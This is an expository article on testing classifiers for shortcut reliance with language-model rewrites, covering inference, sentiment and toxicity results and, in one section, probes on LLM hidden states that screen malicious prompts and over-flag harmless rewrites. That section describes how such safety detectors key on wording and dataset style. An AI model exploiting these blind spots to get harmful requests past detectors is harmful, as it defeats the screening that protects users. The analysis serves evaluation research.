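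| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Texts edited | Average shift | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by premise and hypothesis | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise; "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
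| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise; "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The last row is the strong association mentioned earlier, which Ravuru and Srivastava say neither model exploits. The evidence for this is poor. Removing the pattern shifted BERT's probability by about as much as removing negation did, but the pattern is rare, so the system had only 27 texts to test. The researchers calculated that a test of that size had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed.

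The test statistic here is

t = d√n,

where d is the average shift divided by its standard deviation and n is the number of texts. With d = 0.316 and n = 27, t is 1.64 and the p-value is 0.11. If the same d had come from 100 texts, t would have been 3.16 and the p-value about 0.002, low enough to pass. The result therefore leaves open whether BERT uses the pattern.

Every hypothesis with this pattern contains "never", "none" or "no", so it also has the negation pattern, which both classifiers exploit. By default, the system removes all the listed patterns in a text together. The 7.4-point shift may therefore come partly or entirely from removing negation, and it does not show whether the contrast with "always" or "every" has an additional effect.

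Small samples also weaken the claim that RoBERTa does not rely on three patterns that BERT exploits. For two of them, the test used 75 and 47 texts and gave p-values of 0.10 and 0.17 in a representative run, so RoBERTa may still rely on them a little. The evidence for the claim is stronger for the third pattern, "there" or "is" in the premise, where the p-value was 0.91 and edits that significantly changed BERT's predictions hardly changed RoBERTa's.

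Unlike a word list, code can describe a relation between two sentences, such as shared words or relative length. Code also helped on the online comments in which group names are associated with toxicity. The ten single words with the highest PMI were all insults, while UNMASK's ten patterns included names for six of the eight demographic groups in the dataset.

### Why no sentiment word counted as exploited

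On film reviews, the statistical filter again found ten patterns in each of two datasets. All were lists of evaluative words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", and their average odds ratios were about 5. Thirteen patterns occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none counted as exploited. Removing them shifted the probability by an average of 0.26 points on short review sentences and 0.67 points on full reviews.

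Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the right outcome, because the task measures evaluative words. They add in an appendix that the models had learned to ignore these associations. The test cannot show this, because every edit had to preserve the sentiment. If GPT-4o removes "excellent" from a positive review, the review must still contain praise, either in its other sentences or in new wording.

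A bag-of-words classifier might give "excellent" and "joy" a weight of 2 each and ignore every other word. It would give "an excellent film" a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Rewriting the phrase as "a film that is a joy to watch" would leave the probability at 0.88, while deleting "excellent" would lower it to 0.50. Replacing one evaluative word with another of equal weight therefore doesn't reveal that the classifier depends entirely on such words.

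The null result suggests that BERT did not need those particular words when a review expressed the same opinion in other ways. That would be more reassuring if a simple classifier with a long enough list of evaluative words could not pass the same test. The result also does not rule out every shortcut in the reviews, because the patterns did not include numerical ratings, which earlier researchers found BERT relying on.

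The results for toxic comments also cast doubt on whether the test can separate legitimate clue words from spurious ones. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest shift in the study. This pattern counted as exploited, even though insults are as much a part of toxicity as praise is of a positive review. The shift may have occurred because BERT was poor at recognising subtler hostility, or because GPT-4o made the comments milder while keeping them just toxic enough to pass the check.

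### Harmless rewrites of malicious prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) removed the harm from malicious prompts but kept the sentence pattern. They studied detectors meant to recognise malicious prompts before a language model answers them. The language model first processes the prompt, and a simple classifier then reads the model's hidden state, the vector computed at the last position. Developers hope this vector represents what the prompt means, not just which words it contains.

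The detectors were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections they had trained on. A naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how likely each word or short phrase is under each label, was nearly as accurate, scoring from 84% to 100% and mostly above 95%. This shows that surface wording was enough to separate the two classes, but not that the detectors relied on it.

To test this more directly, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of malicious prompts with harmless words while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then asked it to rephrase the harmless versions using different sentence patterns. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on prompts based on AdvBench, a collection of malicious requests.

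| Language model that the detector reads | Malicious originals | Harmless rewrites | Rephrased harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The correct label changes from "malicious" to "benign" in the rewrites, so an accuracy of 24.4% means that the detector still flagged 75.6% of the harmless prompts. If the rewrites had kept the label "malicious", the same accuracy would mean that the detector had classified most of them as benign. The rephrasing experiment confirms the intended scoring, since the paper describes its high scores as correct predictions of "benign". Across four malicious collections and two sources of benign training prompts, the detectors flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites. One caption in the paper mistakenly says that accuracy on the rewrites stayed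 high.

Wang and colleagues also ran the detectors on the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the question about the Python process, and the detectors flagged 40–80% of them. The researchers conclude that the detectors had learned instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of the meaning of harm.

### The source of the benign prompts

The malicious training prompts came from collections of harmful requests, while the benign ones came from Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction collections with different formatting. A detector could therefore take a shortcut and learn to recognise the collection, much as a fake-news classifier can learn to recognise Reuters. The harmless rewrites kept the style of the malicious collections, so a detector that had learned this style would flag them.

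False alarms on such prompts would still be a failure of the detectors, but this confound limits what the experiment shows about hidden states. The detectors failed to separate harm from style after training on data in which the two went together, so the hidden states may still contain information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly whether the original prompts were malicious, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The paper doesn't report their accuracy on the harmless rewrites, which would have made the comparison more informative.

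The rewrites may also have introduced problems. GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that resembled the harmful ones in sound or form, which can produce odd phrases such as "make a bread". The rephrasing step, which required natural wording, could have fixed these phrases as well as changed the sentence pattern, so some of the recovery in accuracy may come from that fix. The paper also describes no human check that the rewrites were harmless.

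Tsatsos trained detectors on XSTest itself, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts, and tested them on types of prompt that were absent from the training data. The detectors' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best classifier that saw only the text, so the hidden states provided useful information beyond the wording. On a separate set of 2,474 prompts, the advantage was less consistent, ranging from 0.03 to 0.20. Better training data seems to help a detector use more than clue words, but these detectors still flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful in the separate set.

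Poor results on new collections are not enough to identify the cause. Wang and colleagues' detectors recognised fewer than half of the malicious prompts from two collections absent from training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes an earlier study by Fomin in which other detectors' AUC fell by 8 to 16 points on unfamiliar collections. The dataset shortcuts that the study examined did not account for the fall, and the cause remains unclear.

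### What else an edit changes

An ideal minimal edit would change one property of a text and leave everything else as it was. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls generating such texts intractable and treats rewrites by language models as approximations. In one edit by UNMASK, for example, the original hypothesis said that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown", and also removed "all" from two places in the premise.

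The code accepted this edit because its list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot". The sentence is still negative, so any shift in the prediction measures the effect of the listed words and the rewording, not of negation. If a classifier relied on every form of negation, its prediction might hardly change, so the test would underestimate that reliance.

Edits that mistakenly change the correct label have the opposite effect, because a good classifier should change its prediction when the meaning changes. A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits UNMASK accepted and judged that 94 kept the correct label. On MultiNLI the figure was 45 out of 50, and the five failures were borderline cases, such as softening "never" to "rarely". If edits changed the correct label in 10% of texts, and a perfect classifier lowered its probability for the old label by 80 points in those texts, its average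 probability would fall by 8 points, about as much as BERT's did when GPT-4o removed negation.

The real effect of these errors is probably smaller, because they changed the meaning only slightly. The errors also cannot easily explain why RoBERTa hardly reacted to some of the edits that affected BERT, since both classifiers received the same texts. Still, such errors could matter for a shift of 7 or 8 points, though not for one of 67 points.

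A language model judge makes it practical to check many edits, but it makes mistakes. On 1,350 inference items that people often disagree about, Qwen3-32B matched the majority's label 80.3% of the time. Only edits that pass the judge's check enter the test, so if it rejects valid edits with subtle wording, the remaining texts may be unusually easy, and a classifier may seem less dependent on the clue than it is.

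*RATE* (2024), a method for studying programs that score the quality of answers, partly corrects for unintended changes in style. A language model first rewrites a text to change the property of interest, then rewrites the result to change it back. The tester compares the two rewritten versions, since both have passed through the language model. Suppose a classifier gives the original text a probability of 0.90, the version without the clue 0.70, and the version with the clue restored 0.80. Removing the clue appears to lower the probability by 0.20 when the original is the baseline, but by only 0.10 when the restored version is, because the other 0.10 comes from rewriting the text.

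This correction works only if both rewrites introduce similar side effects. If the first rewrite accidentally made a harmful request harmless and the second made it harmful again, the comparison would include the effect of that change in meaning. Someone still has to read a sample of the edits and check their labels.
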